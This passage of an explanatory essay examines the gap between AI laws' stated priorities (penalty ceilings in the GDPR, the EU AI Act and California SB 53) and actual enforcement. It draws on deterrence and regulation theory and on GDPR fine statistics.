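# The gap between stated and enforced priorities in AI regulation

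## What counts as a stated priority and what counts as enforcement

Artificial intelligence (AI) laws state many duties, but regulators enforce only some of them. A company may have to test a model for dangerous abilities, publish a summary of its training data, keep its servers secure and explain to a customer why a program refused her a loan. Most of these duties come with a maximum penalty, but the size of that penalty does not determine how often regulators enforce the duty. Regulators can bring many cases under a duty with a lower maximum penalty while almost never enforcing the one with the highest.

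The *stated priority* of a duty is the weight the law gives it, judged by its wording, its maximum penalty and the date it takes effect. The *enforcement gap* is the difference between that weight and how far regulators act on breaches. The gap matters a great deal for *catastrophic-risk provisions*, which are legal duties that target rare and very large harms from advanced AI, such as a mass-casualty attack planned with a model's help or a model that escapes human control. California enacted its version in 2025, and the European Union began to enforce its own in August 2026. Neither has much of a record yet, so anyone who wants to know whether regulators will enforce them has to rely on older laws, which regulators have had years to enforce.

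### The four regimes

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has governed the use of information about identifiable people in the EU since May 2018. It affects AI systems because they train on personal data and help make decisions about people, though it was not written specifically for AI. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions. Every member state has at least one data protection authority, an independent regulator that can act against companies and public bodies, though each state decides whether its authority may fine public bodies. When a company operates in several member states, the authority in the state where it has its main establishment takes the lead. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, recall that Ursula von der Leyen and Angela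 Merkel called in 2019 for a "GDPR for AI". They expected the EU's high regulatory capacity to lower the chance that its AI rules would be hard to enforce, and the GDPR's enforcement record is one way to check that expectation.

American bank supervisors have dealt with models for longer. Banks use models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default, and a bad model can lose a bank a lot of money. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explained how to manage that risk in *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). In April 2026 both agencies, with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Each document is *supervisory guidance*, a regulator's statement of good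 practice that is not binding law. Bank examiners apply it, mostly confidentially. The new version does not cover generative or agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans some practices outright, places duties on *high-risk AI systems* (AI in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring, or in regulated products), and has separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Providers of the most capable models must also address *systemic risk*. The European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence among these risks. The AI Office, a body within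 the Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models. It also supervises systems that a provider builds on its own model, with some exceptions, and AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. The Act applies to providers that sell into the EU wherever they are based, according to the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

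The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as "large" developers and have heavier duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties under the law.

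### Reading priorities from penalty ceilings

A penalty ceiling is the easiest sign of priority to compare, because it is a number. European ceilings have two parts, a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover, and for most companies the higher of the two applies. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, a 4 percent ceiling comes to €400 million and a 2 percent ceiling to €200 million. In both tiers of the GDPR, and in the AI Act's 7 percent and 3 percent tiers, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million, so the fixed sums matter only to smaller firms.

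Article 83 of the GDPR divides the law's duties into two tiers. The 4 percent tier covers the basic principles, the need for a legal basis, transfers of data abroad, and the rights of individuals, including the right in Article 22. The 2 percent tier covers security, data protection by design, and the *impact assessment*, the written risk analysis that Article 35 requires before high-risk processing. The duties in this lower tier are mostly *preventive duties*, which require a company to assess or reduce a risk before anyone is harmed. The EU's legislators therefore gave the duties that most resemble AI safety rules the lower maximum fine.

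The two tiers are not fully separate. Article 5, in the 4 percent tier, includes a general principle that organisations must keep data secure, so an authority can often treat a security failure as a breach of that principle as well as of the specific security duty. Defying an authority's order also falls in the 4 percent tier. A company that skips an impact assessment risks a fine of up to 2 percent, but if it then refuses an order to write one, it risks up to 4 percent.

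The AI Act has more tiers. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, lists maximum fines of 7 percent for prohibited practices, 3 percent for breaching most duties concerning AI systems, and 1 percent for giving authorities wrong or misleading information. Providers of general-purpose models have a separate maximum, also 3 percent. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, this maximum is the same for a provider that has no copyright policy, one that fails to reduce a systemic risk, and one that refuses the Commission access to its model.

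| Law | Duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Basic principles, legal basis, individual rights, transfers abroad, obeying orders | 4% of turnover or €20 million |
| GDPR | Security, data protection by design, impact assessments | 2% or €10 million |
| AI Act | Prohibited practices | 7% or €35 million |
| AI Act | Most other duties concerning AI systems | 3% or €15 million |
| AI Act | Correct information for authorities | 1% or €7.5 million |
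| AI Act | All duties of general-purpose model providers | 3% or €15 million |
| SB 53 | Required documents, truthful statements, incident reports, following one's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| US bank guidance | Managing model risk | None for departing from the guidance alone |

The maximum fine is the same for every duty on general-purpose models, so those duties can't be ranked by penalty. The wording of the law gives some indication of priority, since only the most advanced models carry systemic-risk duties and the Commission must weigh the gravity of a breach when it sets a fine. But the shared maximum gives the AI Office no reason to look at loss of control before copyright paperwork. A company that mishandles a catastrophic risk also faces a lower maximum fine than one that runs a banned system for scoring people unfairly.

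California's ceiling of $1 million is far lower than either European one. It is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that can incur it, and 0.01 percent for a company with $10 billion in revenue, although penalties for several violations can add up. An analysis for the California Legislature lists a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million among the changes to the bill. The cut is weak evidence that legislators came to care less about catastrophe, because ceilings are set through bargaining and legislators may have to accept a low one to get a duty into law. SB 53 also requires developers below the revenue line to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large developers.

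Ceilings on fines show only part of a law's priorities, because its start dates can suggest different ones. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the EU's AI Act. It kept the 3 percent ceiling for high-risk systems but postponed the main duties under it to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban is listed among the prohibited practices and applies from 2 December 2026.

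### The enforcement ladder

Enforcement is a series of steps, and a regulator can stop at any of them. The steps below are based on the powers in the GDPR (consolidated text on EUR-Lex) and those of the AI Office.

1. **Informal contact.** The regulator talks to the company. The law firm WSGR reports that the AI Office has described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool for checking compliance, with formal powers to follow if the talks fail.
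2. **Information request.** A data protection authority can order a company to hand over any information it needs. The AI Office can request documents from a model provider, who risks a fine for an incomplete or misleading answer. With the AI systems that it supervises, the Office can choose between a simple request, which the company may decline, and a formal decision, which it may not.
3. **Investigation.** Data protection authorities can audit a company and enter its premises. The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model directly. When it inspects the provider of an AI system, its officials can copy records, question staff and seal rooms.
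4. **Order.** A data protection authority can warn or reprimand a company, or order it to change its processing by a deadline. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 93* page speaks of "requesting" measures, including steps to reduce a systemic risk, but a provider that ignores the request can face a fine.
5. **Fine or ban.** The Commission must first send a model provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. Besides fining, it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Data protection authorities can fine a company or ban its processing.
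6. **Appeal.** Companies challenge GDPR decisions in national courts. The EU's Court of Justice reviews fines under the AI Act and can cancel, reduce or increase them.

Regulators do not have to apply enforcement measures in order of severity. Under the GDPR, an authority may fine a company in addition to other measures or instead of them, and it can also stop at a reprimand. The Omnibus lets the AI Office end a case early. If a company under investigation over an AI system offers commitments, the Office can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Such a case would not appear in a count of fines, even if the company had changed its conduct considerably. If the company breaks its commitments, the Office can reopen the case, fine the company and add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover.

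American bank supervision also has an enforcement ladder, but most of it is not public. An examiner who finds a weakness can issue a *matter requiring attention*, a confidential finding that the bank must correct. Since April 2026, examiners have not been able to issue supervisory criticism solely because a bank departs from the model guidance. According to KPMG, the accounting firm, they must now link poor risk management to unsafe or unsound practices or to a violation of law. SB 53 has almost no ladder. It provides for incident reports and allows the Attorney General to sue, but it grants no power to order a model off the market.

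The stage a case reaches affects what it can prove. An information request is evidence that a regulator is paying attention to a duty, but the company may turn out to have complied. A fine is much stronger evidence, unless a court cancels it. Ten GDPR fines and ten letters from the AI Office are therefore not comparable, even if news reports call both "enforcement".

### The missing denominator

A low number of fines for breaching a duty can have several explanations. Nearly all companies may comply, or those that don't may fix the problem after the regulator raises it informally. The regulator may also be bad at finding breaches, or may find many and choose not to act. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how many breaches took place, and that number is nearly always missing.

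The count is a product of several quantities:

fines = companies under the duty × share in breach × share of breaches found × share of found breaches that end in a fine

The product can hide a lot. Suppose a thousand companies must post a privacy notice on their websites and must also write an internal risk assessment before they launch a product.

| | Privacy notice | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
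| Companies under the duty | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Companies in breach | 20 | 500 |
| Breaches the regulator finds | 20 | 20 |
| Fines | 10 | 10 |

A table of fines would show ten for each duty, even though 2 percent of companies break the notice rule and 50 percent break the assessment rule. A company without a notice has an even chance of a fine, while a company without an assessment has a one in fifty chance. The regulator in this example is equally strict on both duties, fining half of the breaches it finds, but it cannot see most of the missing assessments. A regulator that found all 500 missing assessments and fined only ten companies would produce the same table but need a quite different remedy.

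Preventive duties are especially prone to this problem. Much detection under the GDPR starts with complaints, which anyone can lodge about the use of their own data. A complainant who hears nothing for three months can take the authority to court. People notice when a company ignores a request for their data, but they are unlikely to notice that it never wrote an impact assessment. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models. Both could reveal breaches that the public cannot see, if insiders use them.

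Official records show only some of the breaches against which enforcement would be measured. The GDPR requires each authority to keep internal records of infringements and publish an annual report, but listing the types of infringement in that report is optional. Even complete records would leave out breaches that no authority found. In California, incident reports and companies' assessments of risk from internal use are exempt from the public records law. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual anonymous, aggregate summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary will leave out incidents that never reached the office, such as those a developer illegally failed to report.

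## What theories of enforcement predict

Theory can suggest which breaches a regulator is likely to find and pursue, and so where the enforcement gap should be widest, though it can't show how many breaches occur. The five theories here come from economics, political science, law and sociology. They were developed with burglars, nuclear plants, congressional committees, nursing homes and employers in mind, so each needs some adapting to fit AI developers.

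### Probability times size

The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice. A person offends if the expected utility of doing so is greater than the utility that the same time and resources would bring in some other activity. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

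Y is what the offender gains, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment converted into money, and U measures how much the offender values each outcome. For a company that is indifferent to risk, the formula shrinks to Y − pf. If the gain from a breach is the money saved by not complying, the company obeys the law when

p × f > cost of compliance

A penalty ceiling limits only the size of the fine, f. If the probability of punishment, p, is close enough to zero, companies may have no commercial reason to obey a law even when its ceiling is high.

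The probability of conviction and the size of the fine can substitute for each other. If the chance of conviction is halved and the fine doubled, a risk-neutral offender faces the same expected penalty, while the state spends less on investigators and courts. Becker concludes that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous fine. He sees something like it in Anglo-Saxon countries of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which caught few offenders and punished those few severely. A regulator with a penalty ceiling can't fully adopt this policy. Once the fine has reached its maximum, the regulator can increase deterrence only by catching more offenders.

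Larger penalties may not make up for a lower chance of punishment. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, and statistical estimates for seven American felonies usually supported this view. In his model, this implies that offenders like risk. However, evidence from crimes such as robbery and car theft may not predict how company boards behave.

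Becker mainly wanted to know how much enforcement a society should want. His answer is the policy that minimises the sum of the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the social cost of punishing them. Some offenders go free under that policy, because catching one more would cost more than it saved. Part of any enforcement gap may therefore reflect a sensible decision not to spend more. If real regulators respond to costs as Becker's model recommends, they will bring the cases that cost less to prove. A duty that takes a year of expert testing to check should produce fewer cases than one an official can check from her desk, unless the harm at stake is large enough to justify the testing.

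### A fine weighed against a delayed release

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion is about to release a model, but has not finished a safety evaluation that the law requires. Finishing it would delay the release and cost €100 million in lost sales. With a 3 percent ceiling, the largest possible fine is €600 million, so the fine deters only if

p × €600 million > €100 million

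which means that p must exceed one in six, or about 17 percent.

The developer pays only if the regulator discovers that the evaluation was unfinished, pursues the case as far as a fine, and wins any appeal. If each step has a 50 percent chance of following the one before, p is only 12.5 percent, which is below the required one in six, and the developer does better to release the model. This assumes the maximum fine, paid at once, and a smaller or later fine would deter even less.

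| Fine the developer would pay | Probability needed to outweigh €100 million |
|---|---|
| €600 million, the ceiling | 17% |
| €600 million, paid five years later (discounted at 8% a year) | 24% |
| €200 million | 50% |
| €60 million | No probability is high enough |

Suppose the same developer faces a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, as in California, and a delay would cost it $100 million. A single fine, even a certain one, would cancel 1 percent of the gain from avoiding the delay. For the expected fines to equal that gain, the developer would have to expect 100 violations, each certain to receive the maximum fine, or 600 if each had a one-in-six chance of being punished.

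Even a low cap on fines can be enough to get a company to publish a required document. If writing and publishing the document costs $100,000, the expected penalty from a $1 million fine exceeds that cost whenever the chance of being fined is above 10 percent. But a low cap on its own can't get a company to postpone a valuable release.

The example includes only the fine. In the EU, having to withdraw a model might cost a provider far more than €600 million. A scandal may also drive away customers, and some managers obey the law because it is the law. A company's compliance under a weak fine therefore doesn't prove that the fine caused it.

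### Harm larger than the company

Legislators could instead rely on lawsuits to make companies pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations in choosing between liability and safety rules: whether authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

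*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes injurers who can't pay for all the harm they cause. An injurer with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. In Shavell's larger example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that it shouldn't, one that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on making it safe.

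In Shavell's model, an injurer spends x on care, and spending more lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that causes a loss L. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral company whose assets A are less than L minimizes x + p(x)A instead, so it takes less care.

Suppose that €50 million of precautions would cut the chance of a €20 billion disaster from 3 percent to 2 percent. The precautions would prevent €200 million of expected harm, but they would save a company with €2 billion in assets only €20 million in expected liability, so the company wouldn't take them.

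That result assumes *strict liability*, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a *negligence* rule, a company pays only if it took less than proper care. If a court would accept the precautions as proper care, taking them removes the company's whole liability, worth 3 percent of €2 billion, or €60 million, so the company spends the €50 million. A company with €1 billion would skip the precautions under either rule. Shavell proves more generally that negligence preserves the incentive to take care for some companies that couldn't pay in full, but not for those with the fewest assets.

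Shavell finds a flaw in each of several remedies. Compulsory insurance makes companies pay for the risks they create, but if insurers can't observe how careful their clients are, insured companies may take even less care. A minimum asset requirement shuts out companies that could have paid for the expected losses of their activity, though not for the worst case. Direct safety regulation avoids the asset problem because a company must take precautions before it may operate. But it works only as well as the regulator can design the rules, and a company that follows them still doesn't pay for the harm that remains likely.

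Preventive rules also cost more to enforce than liability for negligence. Courts consider negligence only after someone has been harmed, whereas a regulator has to check companies where nothing has gone wrong. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, treats this as a basic advantage of the negligence rule. A regulator can save money by waiting for an accident before checking whether the company did its risk assessment. But enforcing a preventive duty this way has much the same weakness as liability, because by then the company may be unable to pay the fine.

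Shavell's prediction is more about companies than regulators. Where possible harm exceeds a company's assets and nobody inspects in advance, he predicts that companies with fewer assets will take fewer precautions. This prediction would be less plausible if poorly funded companies in such a field were as careful as rich ones doing equally dangerous work.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress oversees federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, as a later article, *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse*, describes it, Congress looks for problems itself by sampling an agency's procedures. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress creates procedures through which citizens and interest groups can complain, then waits for complaints. Because the complainants do much of the work of finding problems,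 McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a Congress that seems inattentive may have chosen the method that takes less of its own effort.

The theory concerns legislators who oversee agencies, but extending it to regulators who oversee companies seems fair. A data protection authority with a small staff and a heavy workload has the same reasons to let complaints set its agenda. Complaints also help a regulator defend its priorities, because it can point to a person who asked for help.

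Oversight that relies on alarms works only if someone raises them. Hall and Miler (2008), drawing on McCubbins and Schwartz, describe disaffected interests as certain to raise the alarm, which is plausible as long as somebody is disaffected. But a skipped test for dangerous abilities, like a missing impact assessment, gives nobody a grievance unless an accident follows, and that accident could harm a great many people. A system that relies on complaints will neglect such a breach.

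Inspections can partly make up for this, because they produce complaints as well as findings. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) draws on Braithwaite's years of observing inspectors in coal mines and nursing homes. Safety directors and heads of nursing would take the inspector aside, describe a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and point to the files that documented it. In Australia and the United States, nursing home inspectors almost always received a useful tip from a member of staff during an inspection. A regulator that gives up inspections to save money may therefore also lose many of its most useful complaints.

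If the fire-alarm theory holds for regulators, most cases will begin with a complaint, and regulators will bring few cases over breaches that outsiders can't see, even where those breaches are common.

### Persuasion before punishment

In Becker's theory, leaving a breach unpunished weakens deterrence. Ayres and Braithwaite think it may be good practice, because persuasion takes fewer resources than punishment and an inspectorate that prosecutes first will have little time left for inspecting. They also argue that punishing people who meant to comply insults them, and that firms treated this way learn to fight inspectors and search for loopholes.

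Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a strategy called *tit-for-tat*. The regulator cooperates until the company cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it complies again. The political scientist John Scholz had reached this strategy by modelling regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side is tempted to cheat although both do better if both cooperate. Braithwaite reached it by interviewing managers, who cared to varying degrees about profit, their reputation and doing the right thing. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who had worked at the US Office of Price Administration in the Second World War. He thought that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the remaining 75 percent would probably obey if the threat to the 5 percent was credible.

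The threat comes from an *enforcement pyramid*, which starts with persuasion at its base and rises through a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution and suspension of a licence to its permanent loss. The enforcement ladder has a similar order, but Ayres and Braithwaite add that the more severe the penalty at the top, the more of its work a regulator can do at the base, through persuasion.

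A severe penalty deters little when the regulator has no milder ones. A broadcasting regulator whose only real power is to take a station off the air can't use it for ordinary offences, because the public and politicians would think it outrageous. The stations know this and can ignore the threat. On this argument, a regulator with the power to withdraw an AI model that millions of people use also needs smaller penalties that it can actually impose.

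Politics affects smaller penalties too. Ayres and Braithwaite report that federal enforcement under the Clean Water Act had fallen to 27 percent of its 1977 peak by 1982, early in the Reagan presidency. After a public backlash, it exceeded the 1977 level by 30 percent in 1984. The federal workplace safety agency imposed no civil penalties above $100,000 in Reagan's first term and fifty-seven in his second. Such large swings under a single president suggest that the number of cases depends heavily on what an agency thinks is politically safe. Agencies are therefore likely to prefer cases in which the public sees the penalty as deserved and the target has few powerful allies.

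A regulator that rarely punishes may be doing well or badly. Among ninety-six Australian agencies, Braithwaite and his colleagues called one group "benign big guns" because they could close down businesses or halt oil rigs but never, or hardly ever, did so. The study couldn't measure whether these agencies achieved their goals, so it doesn't establish that holding severe powers without using them works. How an agency treats a company that keeps refusing to comply is more useful evidence. An agency that follows the pyramid will escalate, while one that is captured or short of staff will send another letter. Companies notice whether an agency escalates, and in a model by Langbein and Kerwin that Ayres and Braithwaite discuss, a rational company delays compliance and bargains because it loses nothing by waiting unless the penalties rise.

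Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that persuasion also fails against a company that cares only about profit and will meet the regulator just once, and that fines can't stop a manager who is too angry or reckless to weigh the consequences. The theory is more useful after an inspector has found a problem than before. In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) point to extensive research on how inspectors negotiate on site, and they describe a government department whose inflexible use of staff made it harder to adjust its inspections. Braithwaite is not a neutral judge of his own theory, but his web page *Responsive Regulation* lists a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence among the evidence that it works.

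### Compliance on paper

Regulators and companies may also come to agree on a version of compliance that does little. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act, which banned discrimination without clearly defining it. According to the summary of her 1992 article in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), a law leaves organisations to work out its meaning for themselves when it has ambiguous terms, focuses on procedures and is weakly enforced. Employers created new offices, posts and grievance procedures, and they copied each other's arrangements when these survived or avoided a legal challenge.

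Edelman and two co-authors extended the argument in 1999. Employers believed that a grievance procedure would protect them in court, whether or not it reduced discrimination. Some courts then began to accept such procedures as evidence that the employer had made a reasonable effort, which made the belief partly true. Employers thus helped shape the law they were supposed to follow. Other courts, however, held employers liable despite their procedures.

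AI laws have at least some of these features. A duty to "mitigate systemic risk" is vague in much the same way as a ban on discrimination, and many of the duties require companies to document something. Under SB 53, a developer writes the framework it must follow. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a similar arrangement, *enforced self-regulation*, in which companies write their own rules, but a public body ratifies those rules and steps in when private enforcement fails. Edelman's work suggests that the public body may check only that the rules exist, not whether they reduce the risk.

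If she is right, regulators will pursue companies whose documents are missing, late or plainly false, and leave alone those with complete documents but poor safeguards. Her prediction would fail if a regulator rejected a well-written risk assessment because the safeguards it describes don't work.

### Predictions to check against the record

The table shows what four of the theories predict about which breaches regulators will pursue. Breaches that can be proved from documents are often cheap to pursue, but a breach can have one feature without the other. An official can cheaply test a public chatbot for banned output without seeing any internal documents, while a case built on ten million company emails relies on documents and is very expensive.

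| Enforcement should favour breaches that... | Theory | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| have a complainant | McCubbins and Schwartz, extended to regulators | Regulators open many cases on their own initiative over duties that outsiders can't observe |
| officials can prove from documents | Edelman | Regulators penalise companies whose documents are complete but whose safeguards fail |
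| are cheap to prove | Becker | Regulators pursue costly technical cases while leaving easier ones of similar gravity alone |
| are politically safe to pursue | Ayres and Braithwaite | Regulators use their strongest powers against popular or well-connected companies and persist when governments object |

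## Which data protection duties draw fines

European authorities have fined companies under the GDPR since 2018, long enough to test some of these predictions. The best-known source is the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of publicly known fines run by the law firm CMS. Its latest report on the database, *Numbers and Figures* (2026), counts 2,685 fines worth about €6.11 billion up to 1 March 2026. The *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), published in January by the law firm DLA Piper, gives a total of €7.1 billion since May 2018, including about €1.2 billion from the latest year.

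Most of the difference comes from the €746 million fine that Luxembourg's authority imposed on Amazon in 2021. DLA Piper included the fine because a court had upheld it in March 2025, but CMS's *Executive Summary* (2026) reports that a court set it aside a year later and sent the case back to the authority. DLA Piper's figure may also be too high for France, because the firm couldn't always separate GDPR fines from fines under e-privacy rules.

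Both totals depend on a few very large fines. The ten largest in the tracker add up to €4.2 billion, or 69 percent of the money, while the other 2,675 average about €0.7 million. Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp received six of the ten, and Ireland's authority imposed nine. Several of the ten could still be overturned. Four, worth €2.34 billion together, followed binding decisions by the European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between national authorities. Meta and TikTok have challenged those decisions in the EU's General Court, and the board's annual report for 2025, EDPB (2026), lists the challenges as ongoing. A single judgment could change a ranking of duties by money, so the number of fines is a better guide to what regulators usually act on.

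### Fines that never become public

The number also comes from a tracker that is missing most fines. The EDPB table for 2025 adds up to 2,161 fines in 30 countries. *GDPR breaches led to over €1B in fines in 2025* (2026), by the software company Surfshark, reports just over 330 fines from that year in the tracker as of early January 2026. That is about 15 percent of the EDPB total, even though the tracker also covers British fines and the EDPB table doesn't. Some decisions from 2025 will have reached the tracker later, but probably not enough to close the gap.

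The tracker can miss most of a country's fines. Slovakia imposed 542 fines in 2025, more than any other country, but the tracker can list at most 106 Slovak fines for the whole period since 2018. This is because Slovakia is not among the four countries with the most fines in the tracker (Spain, Italy, Romania and Poland), and the lowest count among those four is 106.

National law explains part of this. CMS points out that publishing a decision counts as a separate penalty in some countries, so authorities there can't publish everything. Some authorities publish fines of a few hundred euros and others only the large ones. Surfshark summarises a 2025 study by Baquero and colleagues, who rated how openly 23 authorities disclose their fines and placed Germany, Slovakia and Austria at the bottom. According to the official figures, those three countries imposed 1,099 fines in 2025, just over half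 of the European total.

Spain accounts for 39 percent of the fines in the tracker, so any ranking of violations based on the tracker describes Spain much better than Germany or Slovakia. The fines missing from it are probably mostly small, since the average Slovak fine in 2025 was under €900, but a small fine is still evidence that an authority found a breach and acted on it.

### The ranking by type of violation

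The tracker assigns each fine to one of nine types. CMS's *Executive Summary* (2025) gives counts for the three most common, out of 2,245 fines up to 1 March 2025.

| Type of violation | Fines | Share of all fines | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient legal basis for using the data | 669 | 30% | €2.9 million |
| Breach of the general principles | 644 | 29% | €3.8 million |
| Insufficient security | 418 | 19% | €2.0 million |

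The order was the same in March 2026. Breaches of individual rights came fourth and failures to inform people fifth, and CMS found very few fines for refusing to cooperate with an authority or for not appointing a data protection officer. Solicitors Journal's *GDPR fines surge as France, U.K. lead* reports a separate 2026 count of 849 fines for lacking a legal basis, worth €2.99 billion.

Surfshark counted 97 security fines among decisions dated 2025, up from 69 the year before, and security became the most common type. Lack of a legal basis came third with 90 fines, but those fines totaled €1.03 billion, compared with just over €40 million for security. Four fines, on TikTok, Google (twice) and the clothing retailer SHEIN, made up almost all of the €1.03 billion.

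The tracker's labels for violations are imprecise. It has no label for illegal transfers of data abroad, so it lists its two largest transfer fines, €1.2 billion for Meta and €530 million for TikTok, under "insufficient legal basis", and Uber's €290 million transfer fine under general principles. These three fines make up a third of the total value of fines in the tracker.

The more serious difficulty for AI rules is that the types don't separate out the duties that most resemble those rules. In *Investigating GDPR Fines in the Light of Data Flows*, Saemann, Theis and colleagues (2022) obtained the firm's sorting rules. The firm puts fines under Article 25 (data protection by design) and Article 35 (impact assessments) into the general principles, along with much else. It assigns Article 22, on automated decisions, to no type. It sorts a fine for several breaches by the breach that contributed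 most. The published ranking therefore can't show how often authorities enforce these duties, so the evidence has to come from people who went through the cases one by one.

### What researchers found in the decisions

*The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (Ruohonen and Hjerppe, 2020) is the earliest of these studies and now mostly of historical interest. Ruohonen and Hjerppe machine-translated 294 decisions available by September 2020 and recorded which articles they cited. Articles on the general principles, lawfulness and security came up most often, and the same three subjects have led every edition of the tracker's ranking cited above. They also tried to predict the size of fines. Fines citing the three leading articles did not stand out by amount, and the country that imposed the fine was statistically more informative than the article cited.

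Saemann and colleagues studied 856 fines up to September 2021. Two of the researchers sorted the tracker's summaries into their own categories, after first coding the same 100 cases and nearly always agreeing. A fine could fall into several categories. Nearly half (409) involved data that an organisation had no legal basis to use, 186 involved weak defences against attack or misuse, and 107 involved poor control over who could open the data.

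The researchers also asked whether each failure was technical, such as a badly configured server, or organisational, such as having no procedure for answering requests. They judged 405 fines purely organisational, 65 purely technical and 369 a mixture. The study's abstract highlights 601 organisational and 314 technical fines, but those figures cover only failures at the data collection stage, and many fines count in both. The coding also leaned towards mixed causes, because the researchers marked a security case as technical unless the summary ruled that out. The numbers do support the conclusion that authorities seldom fine a purely technical fault.

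*The Gap Between Data Rights Ideals and Reality* (Potter, Corren and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 201 studies, news articles and other sources on the rights that the GDPR gives individuals. It found few fines for breaches of rights other than information and access, and none concerning automated decisions. That count may be too low, since the Italian authority's cases against the food-delivery company Foodinho also dealt with automated decisions. Parts of the review are out of date. For example, it describes Slovakia as lenient, which is hard to reconcile with the country's 542 fines in a year.

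### Articles 22, 25, 32 and 35 compared

If legislators' priorities guided enforcement, duties in the GDPR's 4 percent tier should attract more fines than those in the 2 percent tier. The table shows each duty's tier and the number of fines Saemann and colleagues counted for it.

| Duty | Penalty tier | Fines among 856, to September 2021 | How an outsider might notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
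| Having a legal basis (Article 6) | 4% | 409 | Receives an unwanted call, or sees a camera |
| Defences against attack or misuse (Article 32) | 2% | 186 | Data leaks, and the organisation may have to report it |
| Answering access requests (Article 15) | 4% | 62 | Gets no answer |
| Data protection by design (Article 25) | 2% | 57 | Sometimes sees it in a product's settings |
| Impact assessment (Article 35) | 2% | 16 | Rarely can, because the document is internal |
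| Automated decisions (Article 22) | 4% | No separate count; Potter and colleagues found none | Rarely can, because the person may not know a program decided |

The penalty tier explains very little of the difference in how often authorities fine breaches of each duty. Both tiers contain a duty that authorities enforce often and another that they hardly enforce. Authorities issued three times as many fines over security, which is in the lower tier, as over access requests, which are in the upper one. The study found 182 fines over individual rights, of which access, erasure and objection account for 160. That leaves about 22 for all the other rights combined, which is a rough upper limit for Article 22.

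The comparison has two weaknesses. Security is also one of the general principles in the upper tier, so it is not purely a lower-tier duty. More importantly, the duties don't apply to equal numbers of organisations. Every organisation that holds personal data has to protect it, but only those planning high-risk processing need an impact assessment. If one organisation in twelve needed one, 16 fines over assessments and 186 over security would be about the same rate per organisation covered. Article 22 is narrower still, since it covers only decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. Narrower scope explains some of the low counts, but nobody knows how much.

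Ease of proof doesn't explain the pattern well either, at least in its simplest form. A missing impact assessment is among the easiest breaches to prove, because the authority only has to ask for the document. Yet the study found only 16 such fines. Authorities fine companies for inadequate security far more often, even though proving it can take a technical investigation.

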